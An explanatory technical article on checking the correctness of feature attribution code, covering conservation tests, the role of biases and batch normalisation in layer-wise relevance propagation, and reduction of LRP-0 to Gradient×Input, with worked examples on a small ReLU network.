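# Checking that feature attribution code is correct: conservation tests and reduction to simpler methods

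## What does attribution code compute, and how can it be wrong without anyone noticing?

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine learning model. Given a model and one input, they score each feature of the input (a pixel, a word, a column in a table) for its contribution to the model's output. With images, people usually draw the scores as a coloured overlay, called a heatmap or saliency map. Well-known methods include layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), Integrated Gradients (IG), DeepLIFT and several based on the Shapley value from game theory.

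Many users get these methods from software packages such as Captum, Zennit, iNNvestigate or SHAP. Others write their own code. For example, Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) built a small LRP toolbox for transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*. In both cases the code returns a list of numbers, and the user needs some reason to believe that they are the numbers the method defines.

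### The model and its gradient

Attribution methods treat a trained model as a function f that takes a list of numbers x = (x1, x2, …), called the features, and returns one number, f(x). A classifier returns one number per class, so the user picks a class and uses its score as f(x). This is usually the logit, the raw score before softmax turns the scores of all the classes into probabilities.

The simplest case is a linear model, f(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + b, where the w's are weights and b is the bias, a constant added whatever the input. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, starts from this case because feature i obviously contributes wi·xi. These contributions sum to the output minus b, which belongs to no feature. That leftover constant causes much of the trouble in checking attribution code.

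A neural network stacks many such sums. Each neuron in a layer takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer below and adds its own bias. In many networks it then applies ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Here is a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, small enough to work through by hand:

- h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1)
- h2 = ReLU(3·x1 − x2 + 1)
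- f(x) = 2·h1 − h2 + 0.5

For the input (1, 2), the hidden neurons have the values h1 = 4 and h2 = 2, and the output is 8 − 2 + 0.5 = 6.5.

The gradient lists the derivative of the output f with respect to each feature, which is how fast f changes when that feature moves slightly and the others stay fixed. At (1, 2) both hidden sums are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. If x1 rises by a small amount δ, h1 rises by δ and h2 by 3δ, so f changes by 2δ − 3δ = −δ. If x2 rises by δ, h1 rises by δ and h2 falls by δ, so f changes by 2δ + δ = 3δ. The gradient is therefore (−1, 3). Libraries such as PyTorch compute it automatically, working backward from the output to the input.

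Gradient×Input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature, which gives (−1·1, 3·2) = (−1, 6). On a linear model, this is exactly the explanation wi·xi. On the small network, the two scores sum to 5, although the output is 6.5. The three biases contribute the missing 1.5: 2·1 from the first hidden neuron, −1·1 from the second, and 0.5 at the output. The calculation is correct, but a user who expected the scores to sum to 6.5 would look for a bug.

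### Why a wrong heatmap goes unnoticed

Programmers normally test a program by running it on a case where they know the right answer, but they rarely know the right answer for attribution code. Researchers on software testing call this the oracle problem, which *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) defines as a situation where it is extremely difficult or impossible to verify the result of a test case. A person can work out the attributions by hand for a network with two hidden neurons, but not for VGG-16, a standard image classifier with 138 million weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) acknowledges the general problem in its discussion: "we have no knowledge of the 'correct' saliency maps."

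So people look at the picture and ask whether it makes sense, which is weak evidence. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) compared heatmaps from common methods with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that uses no model or training data. Some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to that output. A heatmap that traces the outline of a bird looks right to a viewer because there is a bird in the photograph, even if the scores have little to do with the network. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, also treats visual inspection as insufficient for judging a heatmap.

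Errors are especially hard to notice in methods that multiply by the input. In the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, the background pixels are zero, so any Gradient×Input program gives the background a score of zero and produces a digit-shaped image, even if every derivative is wrong.

Displaying the scores removes more information. Adebayo and colleagues rescaled their maps to run from −1 to 1, a common step, and note that viewers usually cannot tell from such a map what the original scores summed to. Suppose a Gradient×Input program omits the final multiplication and returns (−1, 3) for the small network instead of (−1, 6). After division by the largest score, the wrong answer becomes (−0.33, 1) and the right one (−0.17, 1). Both pictures show a strong positive score for the second feature and a weak negative score for the first. If the error had multiplied every score by the same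 positive factor, the rescaled pictures would be identical.

A similar problem turned up in a published package. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, tested a rule called LRP-α1β0, which divides a neuron's score among positive contributions only. Their test model had one input, x = 1, one weight of 1 and a bias of −0.25, so its output was 0.75. The bias is negative and gets no share, so the input should get the whole 0.75. Version 2.0.2 of iNNvestigate returned 1. Koenen and Wright suspect that the program counts the negative bias in the positive total, which would explain the result, since 1/(1 − 0.25) × 0.75 = 1. They also describe the difference more neutrally, as another definition of the bias's positive part. Under the usual formula, though, the package's number is wrong, and a rescaled heatmap would not show the error because a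 single score always rescales to 1. *iNNvestigate neural networks!* (2018), which introduced the package, had offered it as a reference implementation for LRP, partly because the lack of such implementations made methods hard to compare.

The obvious remedy is to compare two packages, which is how the discrepancy above was found. Koenen and Wright (2023) ran their own package against five others on 1,600 small random networks, allowing differences of up to 0.000001 for rounding. Most results agreed, but some of the disagreements came from packages that use the same name for slightly different calculations. The deeplift package approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients by sampling the middle of each step, while innsight and Zennit sample the right-hand end. The shap package handles max pooling, a layer that keeps only the largest of several values, in its own way. Such a mismatch doesn't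 show which program follows the definition, and two programs can agree but both be wrong if their programmers misread the same formula. Comparison is also laborious. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) re-implemented every method it studied, benchmarked these versions against the public ones, and then used the public ones.

New architectures introduce new errors that are easy to miss. *HiLRP* (2026), an LRP variant for image transformers, adds a guard because certain normalisation layers, which rescale the values passing through them, can set the relevance in deep layers to zero. (Relevance is the LRP name for the score of an input or of a neuron inside the network.) A program with this fault still runs to the end and produces a map.

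Even a task with known answers offers only partial protection, because those answers can be wrong too. When a language model chooses between "is" and "are", it should rely on the verb's subject, so researchers can check whether an attribution method gives the subject a high score. Arras and colleagues found that an earlier benchmark of this type had taken the first subject in each sentence as the right answer, even where it belonged to a different verb. For one method on the small version of GPT-2, the accuracy reported earlier was about 0.60, which would not look suspicious on its own. Arras and colleagues measured 0.81 with correctly identified subjects.

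### A correct program and a good method

A user might ask whether the program that produced a heatmap computes the method as defined, and whether the method, correctly computed, explains the model well. People often treat these as one question, but they can have opposite answers.

Attribution code can be correct and still produce explanations no better than chance on a given task. Gradient×Input is hard to implement wrongly because, given a working gradient, it is a single multiplication. Yet in the subject-verb test on the small GPT-2, Arras and colleagues measured a mean reciprocal rank of 0.353 for it, compared with 0.360 for random scores and 0.706 for LRP. This measure is 1 when the highest-scored word piece belongs to the subject, 1/2 when the subject's best-placed piece comes second, and so on, averaged over sentences.

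The question about the method is also much harder to settle. Samek and colleagues point out that the field lacks a commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation. Researchers do have criteria for faithfulness, which is roughly how well the scores reflect what the model uses. But *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) documents that different criteria can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of criterion partly determines which explanation is judged better.

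Correct programs can also disagree with each other. Integrated Gradients measures contributions relative to a baseline, a reference input that the user chooses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, apply it to the function f(x1, x2) = x1·x2 at the input (1, 1). With the baseline (0, 0), the scores are (1/2, 1/2). With the baseline (1, 0), they are (0, 1), because only the second feature differs between the baseline and the input. Both results are correct, since each explains the change in the function's output from a different baseline.

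Whether the program is correct is a narrower question, and it has a definite answer. The method is defined by a formula, and the program is correct if its numbers follow from that formula, apart from rounding and any approximation stated as part of the method.

### Two necessary conditions

Testers who have no right answer to compare with can still check properties that any right answer must have. In metamorphic testing, for example, the tester changes the input and checks that the output changes, or stays the same, as it must. *SETA* (2026) explains that a violation signals a potential fault even though nobody knows the correct output for any single input. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) applies this approach to feature attributions by checking whether predictions respond to changes in each feature as its score suggests they should. This mostly tests how good the explanation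 is, while two other kinds of check test the program itself.

One check is to add up the scores. Several methods guarantee that their scores sum to a known quantity, such as the model's output. This property is called conservation for LRP and usually completeness for methods with a baseline. The user computes the known quantity separately and subtracts the actual sum. The difference, called the conservation gap, should be close to zero. Developers of new methods already do this. *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet* (2024) plots the model's output for 100 ImageNet images against the sum of relevance at the input and at two points inside the network. The sums matched the outputs at all three places.

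*MambaLRP* (2024) plots conservation results for Mamba, a newer kind of sequence model. The new LRP variant came close to conservation, with a remaining gap that the researchers put down to biases, while Gradient×Input missed by a wide margin. That miss doesn't mean Gradient×Input was coded badly, because its attributions aren't guaranteed to sum to any particular value on a Mamba model.

The other kind of check, a reduction test, uses settings or a model for which the method must give the same answer as a simpler method. The user runs both and compares them score by score. For example, *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (Koenen and Wright, 2024) cites an earlier proof that LRP-0, the plainest LRP rule, gives the same scores as Gradient×Input on ReLU networks. A program for LRP-0 should therefore return (−1, 6) on the small network above,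 and the user can compute the Gradient×Input scores with automatic differentiation, without any attribution package.

Both tests check necessary conditions. A failure means that either the code is wrong or the user is mistaken about what the method guarantees, but a program can pass and still be wrong. For example, if the correct scores are (−1, 6), then (6, −1), which swaps the two features, and (2.5, 2.5) also pass the conservation test, because all three pairs sum to 5. Comparing each score with the simpler method's would catch both errors, but only at settings where the simpler method is a valid substitute.

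In this literature, "sanity check" often means randomising a model's weights to see whether the heatmap changes, following Adebayo and colleagues. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) still uses the term this way, whereas Arras and colleagues use it for adding up LRP scores to check the code.

### What the scores should sum to

Before adding up the attributions, the user has to know which output the program explains. According to Koenen and Wright (2024), most methods use the value before the final activation that produces class probabilities. But a program will differentiate whichever output it is given. Suppose that the small network is a yes/no classifier that turns its logit of 6.5 into a probability with the sigmoid function. The probability is about 0.9985, and the curve is almost flat there, so Gradient×Input on the probability gives roughly (−0.0015, 0.0090). After rescaling, the heatmap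 is identical to the one for the logit, but the attributions now sum to 0.0075 instead of 5. With softmax over several classes, the heatmap can change too, because the probability also depends on the other classes' logits.

It is also valid to explain the difference between two logits. In their grammar test, Arras and colleagues explained the logit of the predicted verb form minus the logit of the opposite form. The scores then show which inputs favoured "are" over "is", and for methods that divide the output among the inputs, the scores should sum to that difference.

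The expected sums for a fixed f are as follows, where x′ is the baseline. They draw on the groupings in Koenen and Wright (2024) and the formal statements in Sarpong and Commey.

| Method | How it obtains the scores | What they should sum to |
|---|---|---|
| LRP | Passes the output backward and splits it at each layer by stated rules | f(x), if all biases are zero and the rules lose nothing on the way |
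| Integrated Gradients | Averages gradients on the straight line from x′ to x, then multiplies by x − x′ | f(x) − f(x′), apart from the error of using finitely many steps |
| DeepLIFT | Passes the difference from the baseline backward through the layers | f(x) − f(x′) |
| Shapley values | Averages a feature's effect on the output over all orders of adding features | f(x) minus the value with no features present |
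| Gradient×Input | Multiplies each derivative by its feature's value | f(x) on ReLU networks without biases; no fixed quantity in general |
| Gradient | Takes the derivative for each feature | No fixed quantity |
| SmoothGrad | Averages the scores from several noisy copies of the input | No fixed quantity when it averages plain gradients |
| Guided Backpropagation | Computes a gradient but zeroes negative entries on the way back through ReLU | No fixed quantity |
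| Grad-CAM | Uses the gradient of the logit with respect to the last convolutional layer | No fixed quantity |

For the small network with a baseline of (0, 0), the baseline output is 2·1 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, so Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT should produce scores that sum to 6.5 − 1.5 = 5. With a baseline of (1, 0), the baseline output is 0.5 and the scores should sum to 6. If a test compares the sum with f(x) alone, correct code will fail it whenever the baseline output is not zero. For Shapley values, the target depends on how "no features present" is defined. It can mean one fixed reference input or an average over a dataset, in which case the target is the prediction minus the average prediction.

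The plain gradient has no target sum because it measures sensitivity and doesn't divide up the output. Its entries sum to 2 on the small network, but that sum depends on the units of the features. If the second feature were recorded in centimetres instead of metres and the weights adjusted to match, the model would give the same output, but the second derivative would shrink from 3 to 0.03 and the sum would change from 2 to −0.97. For the gradient and related methods, the user has to rely on reduction tests.

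The LRP row lists exact conservation as holding under two conditions, which *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (2020) states together: the rules must not dissipate relevance, and the biases must contribute nothing. One common rule, LRP-ε, adds a small stabilising number ε to the denominator when it splits a score, and the derivation in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) has to assume that ε is negligible for conservation to hold. A user can make ε tiny by changing one setting, but the biases are part of the trained model, so the relevance scores from a correct LRP program run on the unmodified model will usually not sum to the logit.

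## Why are biases set to zero before relevance is added up?

LRP starts with the logit as the relevance of the output neuron, then divides each neuron's relevance among the inputs and bias that produced its value. The bias's share never reaches a feature, so developers set the biases to zero before they add up the features' relevance.

### How the rule divides relevance

Take one neuron with the weighted sum z = c1 + c2 + … + b. Each c is the contribution of one input, meaning the input's value times its weight, and b is the bias. If the neuron has relevance R, the plainest rule, LRP-0, gives input i the amount

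(ci / z) · R

An input that feeds several neurons adds up the amounts from all of them. Activation functions such as ReLU pass relevance back unchanged.

The denominator z includes the bias. Samek and colleagues make this explicit by treating the bias as the weight of an extra input, number 0, whose value is always 1. This extra input gets (b / z) · R, but it isn't a feature, so its share doesn't appear in the heatmap. The real inputs together get

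((z − b) / z) · R = R − (b / z) · R

If a neuron's bias, z and relevance R are all positive, its inputs together get less than R, but if the bias is negative, they can get more. For example, a neuron with a single contribution of 3 and a bias of −2 has z = 1, so its input gets 3R and its bias gets −2R.

LRP-0 becomes unstable when z is close to zero, which can happen when large positive and negative contributions cancel. LRP-ε therefore adds a small positive number ε to the size of the denominator:

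(ci / (z + ε · sign(z))) · R

The stabiliser is given the same sign as z because adding +0.1 to a z of −0.1 would cause the division by zero that the rule is meant to prevent. The stabiliser takes a share of the relevance, as a bias does, so the inputs receive neither the stabiliser's share nor the bias's.

The gap for a whole network follows by adding up these losses. Under LRP-0, the total relevance in one layer equals the total in the layer above, minus (b / z) · R for each neuron in that upper layer. From the output down to the features, this gives

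f(x) − (sum of the scores) = (b / z) · R, summed over all neurons

Formulas in the literature often leave out the bias term. Samek and colleagues write conservation with an approximate-equals sign, while Arras and colleagues write it as a chain of exact equalities. Both address the biases in a footnote. A programmer who reads only the main formula could spend a long time looking for a bug that isn't there.

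### The small network, with and without biases

In the two-neuron network from the previous section, the output neuron's inputs are h1 and h2, and the hidden neurons' inputs are x1 and x2. At the input (1, 2), LRP-0 divides the relevance as follows.

| Neuron | Weighted sum | Relevance | To its first input | To its second input | To its bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 8 − 2 + 0.5 = 6.5 | 6.5 | 8 | −2 | 0.5 |
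| h1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | 8 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| h2 | 3 − 2 + 1 = 2 | −2 | −3 | 2 | −1 |

The first feature gets 2 − 3 = −1 and the second gets 4 + 2 = 6, as with Gradient×Input. The scores again sum to 5, and the three biases get the missing 1.5.

With all three biases at zero, the hidden values become h1 = 3 and h2 = 1, and the output becomes 6 − 1 = 5. LRP-0 now gives h1 a relevance of 6 and h2 a relevance of −1. The features again get −1 and 6, which sum to the new output of 5.

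Arras and colleagues (February 2025) note in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the scores sum to the logit only if all the model's biases are zero, and that developers can use this as a sanity check of an LRP implementation. There are rare exceptions to the "only if", because bias shares can cancel. If the small network's output bias were −1 instead of 0.5, the shares would be −1 + 2 − 1 = 0, and the scores would match the output with every bias still in place. A match on an unmodified model is therefore weak evidence that the code is correct. With the biases at zero, LRP-0 must conserve relevance on any input for which its divisions are defined.

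With LRP-ε, a small gap remains even without biases. These are the sums for the small network with its biases at zero:

| ε | Sum of the scores | Gap to the output of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.801 | 0.199 |
| 0.01 | 4.980 | 0.020 |
| 0.001 | 4.998 | 0.002 |

The gap shrinks in proportion to ε, so a user can run the code at two or three values of ε and check whether the gap approaches zero. If it approaches some other number, the stabiliser isn't the only cause. At ε = 0.1, the output neuron loses about 2% of its relevance and h1 about 3%, but h2 loses 9% because its contributions of 3 and −2 nearly cancel and leave a small denominator. Samek and colleagues consider this a benefit in ordinary use, since the rule suppresses neurons whose evidence is weak or contradictory. Some users choose a large ε for that reason and need to reduce it for the test.

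The same test works for other LRP rules, as long as the shares that a rule gives to a neuron's inputs sum to one. On the small network without biases, LRP-γ with γ = 1 gives scores of about (1.14, 3.86), and LRP-α1β0 gives (1.67, 3.33). Both pairs sum to 5. However, LRP-α1β0 can fail the test because it passes relevance only to positive contributions. If every contribution to a class's negative logit is negative, no input can receive relevance. Arras and colleagues propagate nothing in this case, so the scores sum to zero. It is therefore safer to run the test on a class with a positive logit.

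### Why Gradient×Input passes the same test

Gradient×Input scores also sum to the output on a ReLU network without biases, even though the method doesn't divide relevance among inputs. This is because scaling the input of such a network by a positive factor scales its output by the same factor.

Suppose that someone multiplies every feature by a positive number t. Without biases, every weighted sum in the first layer is also multiplied by t. ReLU preserves this, because ReLU(t·z) = t·ReLU(z) whenever t is positive. The second layer therefore receives values that are t times as large, and so on up to the output:

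f(t·x) = t · f(x)

In the small network without biases, doubling the input from (1, 2) to (2, 4) doubles the output from 5 to 10. With biases, the output goes from 6.5 to 11.5 instead of doubling to 13.

Mathematicians call this property positive homogeneity. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* relies on it for networks of this kind, and notes that max pooling and min pooling have it too. Average pooling has it because an average is a weighted sum without a bias.

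Now take the derivative of both sides with respect to t. By the chain rule, the left side gives each feature's value times the derivative of f for that feature, evaluated at t·x, and the right side gives f(x). Setting t = 1 leaves

x1 · ∂f/∂x1 + x2 · ∂f/∂x2 + … = f(x)

The left side is the sum of the Gradient×Input scores. This result is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. The derivative doesn't exist where a hidden sum is exactly zero, but this does no harm in practice because the calculation multiplies whatever slope the library uses for ReLU at that point by a sum of zero.

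The theorem also explains why the bias test for Gradient×Input doesn't work for every activation function. Consider a neuron with one input of 3, a weight of 1, no bias and an activation that squares the weighted sum. Its output is 9 and its derivative is 6, so Gradient×Input gives 18. LRP-0 passes the relevance of 9 back through the activation unchanged. LRP-0 therefore conserves relevance with a range of activations once the biases are removed, while Gradient×Input also needs a network whose output scales in proportion to its input.

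### Running the test

1. Copy the model and switch the copy to evaluation mode, so that its layers behave as they do when making predictions.
2. Merge any batch normalisation into the neighbouring layer, as described below.
3. Set every additive constant in the copy to zero.
4. Run the copy on the chosen input and write down its output for the chosen class.
5. Run the attribution code on the copy, for the same input and class, and add up the scores.
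6. Subtract this sum from the output in step 4.

The new scores must be compared with the new output. On the small network, comparing them with the old output gives 6.5 − 5 = 1.5, the gap that the test was supposed to remove.

Before running any attribution code on a ReLU network, you can quickly check whether step 3 missed any biases by doubling the input and seeing whether the output doubles. This is more reliable than checking that an input of zeros gives an output of zero. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x − 1) has a bias but returns 0 for an input of 0. Doubling the input from 3 to 6 reveals the bias, because the output rises from 2 to 5 instead of 4.

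Removing the biases can also cause a crash unrelated to conservation. If an image has a black patch and black pixels are stored as zeros, a neuron that covers only that patch now has a weighted sum of exactly zero, and LRP-0 has to compute 0/0. Adding a tiny ε to the denominator prevents this if the program treats the sign of zero as positive. PyTorch's sign function returns 0 for 0, so a direct translation of the LRP-ε formula still divides by zero. An example custom stabiliser in Zennit's *Using Rules, Composites, and Canonizers* adds 1 to the sign wherever the value is zero. Arras and colleagues avoid the problem by computing LRP-0 through gradients, which involves no division.

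### Constants that are easy to miss

Many image networks contain batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer using statistics collected in training. At prediction time it subtracts a stored mean m, multiplies by a fixed factor k, and adds a learned shift d:

k · (z − m) + d

The factor k is a learned scale divided by the stored standard deviation, with a small constant to prevent division by zero. The layer has two additive constants, the shift d and the term −k·m, where m is the stored mean, and it is easy to remove only one. PyTorch stores the shift as a parameter named "bias", but it stores the mean as "running_mean", which isn't a parameter. A loop that sets every parameter named "bias" to zero therefore removes d but leaves −k·m.

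Suppose the first hidden neuron of the small network were built this way, with weights of 2 and 2, no bias of its own, and batch normalisation with m = 2, k = 1/2 and d = 2. For the input (1, 2), the weighted sum is 6, and the layer outputs (6 − 2)/2 + 2 = 4, as before. The user then sets everything named "bias" to zero. The first hidden value becomes (6 − 2)/2 = 2, the second becomes 1, and the output is 4 − 1 = 3. Correct LRP-0 code still returns (−1, 6), which sums to 5, so the gap is −2, and the user would probably blame the attribution code. An input of zeros wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the output there is 0. Doubling the input to (2, 4) would, because the output rises from 3 to 8 instead of doubling to 6.

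The usual solution is to merge batch normalisation into the layer next to it. Both are fixed linear operations at prediction time, so a single layer can do the work of the two. Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search*, give the formulas for both orders. In simplified notation, for a layer with weight w and bias b, they are:

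| Order | New weight | New bias |
|---|---|---|
| Linear layer, then batch normalisation | k · w | k · (b − m) + d |
| Batch normalisation, then linear layer | w · k | w · (d − k · m) + b |

In the example, the merged neuron has weights of 1 and 1 and a bias of (0 − 2)/2 + 2 = 1, the same as the original neuron. All the constants are now in that one bias, which the user can set to zero. The merging has to come first, because zeroing the biases before merging gives a new bias of (0 − 2)/2 + 0 = −1.

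VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, three common families of image networks, place batch normalisation directly after a linear or convolutional layer, so the first row of the table covers them. The reverse order is a problem when the convolution pads the edges of its input with zeros. The padding doesn't go through batch normalisation, so the constants contribute less near the border than in the middle of the image. As Pahde and colleagues point out, the merged bias then varies with position, which a standard convolution can't represent. Setting m and d to zero directly avoids this in the conservation test, because the remaining multiplication by k merges without any position-dependent bias.

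DenseNet, another image network, has a ReLU between batch normalisation and the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues swap the batch normalisation and the ReLU, which requires a modified ReLU that replaces values below a threshold with the threshold. The threshold depends on the stored mean and the shift, so it is another additive constant, although it isn't listed as a bias in any layer. Setting the mean and the shift to zero before the swap makes the threshold zero, so the modified ReLU becomes an ordinary one when k is positive.

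Another reason to merge layers in LRP is that some rules give two consecutive linear layers different scores from the single layer that computes the same function, as Zennit's guide explains. Two correct programs can therefore give different scores for the same model because only one of them merges batch normalisation. Zennit merges layers with tools called canonizers, which change the model temporarily. The guide warns users not to save the model while a canonizer is active, since the file would contain the altered weights.

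Input centring is another source of hidden constants. Image pipelines typically subtract an average colour from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation. For example, a Zennit test script posted on GitHub uses an average of 0.485 and a standard deviation of 0.229 for the red channel, so a red value of 0 enters the network as about −2.12. If the centring happens before the model, the features are the centred values, and Gradient×Input has to multiply the gradient by those values. If the centring is the model's first layer and the features are raw pixels, the −2.12 is an additive constant, and the user has to remove it along with the other constants. Taking the gradient with respect to the centred values but multiplying it by raw pixels breaks conservation even when every bias is zero.

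### The modified model is only a test object

In the worked example, the scores were (−1, 6) both with and without biases. This happened only because both hidden neurons stayed active. At the input (1, 3.5), the second hidden neuron has a weighted sum of 3 − 3.5 + 1 = 0.5, so it is on. Without its bias the sum is −0.5, and ReLU switches the neuron off:

| | Output | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Sum of the scores |
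|---|---|---|---|---|
| With biases | 11 | −1 | 10.5 | 9.5 |
| Without biases | 9 | 2 | 7 | 9 |

The first feature counts against the output in the original model and in favour of it in the modified one. Both results are correct, but they explain different functions. In a large network, removing the biases can switch many neurons on or off and change the predicted class, so a heatmap of the modified model should not be used to explain the original. *Bias Also Matters* (2019) observes that biases contribute non-negligibly to the correctness of a network's predictions. The test result applies to the original model only in that the same attribution code runs on both.

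Setting biases to zero leaves the code that handles them untested. For example, the unusual LRP-α1β0 result that Koenen and Wright found in iNNvestigate depended on a negative bias. With that bias at zero, the package and the usual formula both give 1, so the package would pass the test.

### Keeping the biases and accounting for them

One way to test the bias code is to leave the model unchanged and record the relevance each bias receives. The scores and bias shares should then sum to the original output, which in the small network is 5 + 1.5 = 6.5. In the iNNvestigate case, the usual formula assigns no relevance to the negative bias, so the test would fail, with a total of 1 against an output of 0.75.

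For LRP-0 on a ReLU network, automatic differentiation can compute the bias shares independently of the attribution code. LRP-0 treats a bias like any other input and gives the same scores as Gradient×Input, so each bias's share is its value multiplied by the derivative of the output with respect to that bias. In the small network, the derivatives are 2 and −1 for the hidden biases and 1 for the output bias, which gives shares of 2, −1 and 0.5. PyTorch computes these derivatives in the same backward pass as the gradient for the features. Other rules divide the relevance differently, so the program has to store each bias's share as it computes them.

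Another approach is to spread the biases' shares over the inputs, so that the scores sum to the original output with nothing left over. *Bias Also Matters* proposes an algorithm of this general kind, which starts at the output and attributes each layer's bias to that layer's inputs. There are simpler versions too. A program can leave the bias out of the denominator, which divides all of a neuron's relevance in proportion to the inputs' contributions, or it can divide each bias equally among the neuron's inputs. For the small network at (1, 2), the results are:

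| Treatment of the biases | Score of x1 | Score of x2 | Left with the biases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 as defined | −1 | 6 | 1.5 | 6.5 |
| Bias left out of the denominator | −3.61 | 10.11 | 0 | 6.5 |
| Bias divided equally among the inputs | 0.03 | 6.47 | 0 | 6.5 |

All three totals are right, but the scores differ a great deal, and the first feature's score changes sign. Spreading is useful for checking that no relevance gets lost between layers, but its scores belong to a different method, so a user who wants LRP-0 should switch it off afterward. The two versions also behave oddly at the input (0, 0), where the small network's output of 1.5 comes entirely from biases. Leaving the biases out of the denominator means dividing by zero, while dividing them equally gives each feature a score of 0.75, although neither feature contributed anything.

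Setting Zennit's zero_params option to "bias" makes the bias zero while the program computes relevance, but the model's prediction still uses it. This is easy to confuse with zeroing the model's own biases. On the small network, the scores should sum to 6.5 with the option and to 5 on a copy with zeroed biases. The option is off by default. According to Zennit's reference page, the default ε for LRP-ε is 0.000001, and an ε of 0 produces LRP-0.

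Users of these libraries should also check how much relevance the backward pass starts with. The example code in Zennit's *Getting started* starts with a relevance of 1 for the chosen class, whereas the formulas above start with the logit. On the zeroed small network, LRP-0 then returns (−0.2, 1.2), which sums to 1. The documentation for Captum's LRP code warns that its attributions also sum to 1, whereas in other implementations they sum to the prediction score. To compare such attributions with the logit, the user has to multiply them by the logit.

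A bias option doesn't guarantee that every constant is gone. One Zennit user reported on GitHub that batch normalisation layers in ResNet18, a small image classifier, still seemed to leak relevance with zero_params set to "bias". The scores are therefore worth adding up even when a library offers to ignore the biases.

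## Which settings should turn one backward-pass method into another?

Suppose a user wants LRP-0 but forgets to reset an option, so the program runs LRP-γ, a rule that favours positive weights. On the small network without biases, at the input (1, 2), the program returns about (1.14, 3.86) instead of (−1, 6). Both pairs sum to 5, so the program passes the conservation test even though the first score has the wrong sign.

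A reduction test catches this mistake because it compares every score with the simpler method's. The largest difference here is about 2.14, far too large to be rounding error.

Gradient×Input is the most useful simpler method for checking LRP. Its gradient comes from the automatic differentiation used to train networks, which has had far more testing than any attribution package.

### Why LRP-0 equals Gradient×Input on a ReLU network

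Several papers prove this, and all the proofs depend on the same cancellation. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, followed relevance through two layers and found that the middle neuron's value cancels. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* gives a proof by induction, and Arras and colleagues prove the result one layer at a time.

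LRP-0 gives every neuron a relevance equal to its value times the derivative of the output with respect to that value. The proof starts at the output and works down through the layers.

1. **The output neuron.** Its relevance is f(x), its value is f(x), and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds.

2. **A weighted sum.** Neuron j computes zj = a1·w1j + a2·w2j + … + bj, where the a's are the values of its inputs. Suppose the claim holds for neuron j, so its relevance is zj · ∂f/∂zj. LRP-0 then gives input i the amount

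   (ai·wij / zj) · zj · ∂f/∂zj = ai · wij · ∂f/∂zj

The two zj's cancel. Summing the resulting amount over every neuron that input i feeds gives ai · (wi1·∂f/∂z1 + wi2·∂f/∂z2 + …). By the chain rule, the sum in parentheses is ∂f/∂ai, so the claim holds for input i too.

3. **A ReLU.** LRP passes relevance through it unchanged. If the ReLU is active, its output equals its input and its slope is 1, so the value and the derivative are the same on both sides. If it is inactive, its output is 0 and so is its relevance, and the derivative below it is also 0.

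Repeating steps 2 and 3 down to the features gives each feature its value times its derivative, which is Gradient×Input. In the small network without biases, for example, h1 has a value of 3, a derivative of 2 and a relevance of 6. The second feature contributes 2 of h1's value of 3, so LRP-0 gives it (2/3) · 3 · 2 = 4. The 3s cancel, leaving the feature's contribution times h1's derivative.

### What the match depends on

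The proof assumes that both programs explain the logit. Each of its other assumptions corresponds to a setting or layer type that can make correct programs disagree.

**ε must be zero.** If ε is positive, the denominator no longer cancels, and a factor of z/(z + ε) remains at every active neuron. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (Bassi, Decherchi and Cavalli, 2024) uses this factor in a short implementation of LRP-ε. At each active ReLU, the backward pass multiplies by a/(a + ε) instead of the usual 1, where a is the ReLU's output. Multiplying the result by the input gives the LRP-ε scores.

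This provides a reference for LRP-ε at the value of ε actually used, which a test at ε = 0 cannot do. For ε = 0.1 on the small network without biases, the two factors are 3/3.1 and 1/1.1, and the scores are about (−0.79, 5.69). A program that also applies ε at the output neuron multiplies both scores by 5/5.1, which gives (−0.78, 5.58). Bassi and colleagues use LRP-0 for the last layer, so a user has to do the same before comparing scores. They also warn that their code goes wrong if the network overwrites the stored ReLU outputs or uses one ReLU module in several places.

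If a program has to keep a tiny ε, the largest mismatches with Gradient×Input tend to come from neurons whose contributions nearly cancel.

**The denominator must include the bias.** Otherwise, zj doesn't cancel. On the small network with biases, leaving the bias out gave (−3.61, 10.11) instead of (−1, 6). Setting the biases to zero would make the two variants identical and hide the difference, so it is better to run this reduction test on the unmodified model, where it also checks the code that handles biases.

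**The network needs suitable activation functions.** *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* shows that, at an activation function g, LRP replaces the slope g′(z) in the chain rule with the ratio g(z)/z. LRP therefore matches Gradient×Input when the slope and the ratio are equal. For ReLU, both are 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. They are also equal for Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative values by a small constant. For a sigmoid at z = 2, however, the ratio is about 0.44 and the slope about 0.105, so LRP passes back roughly four times as much as Gradient×Input.

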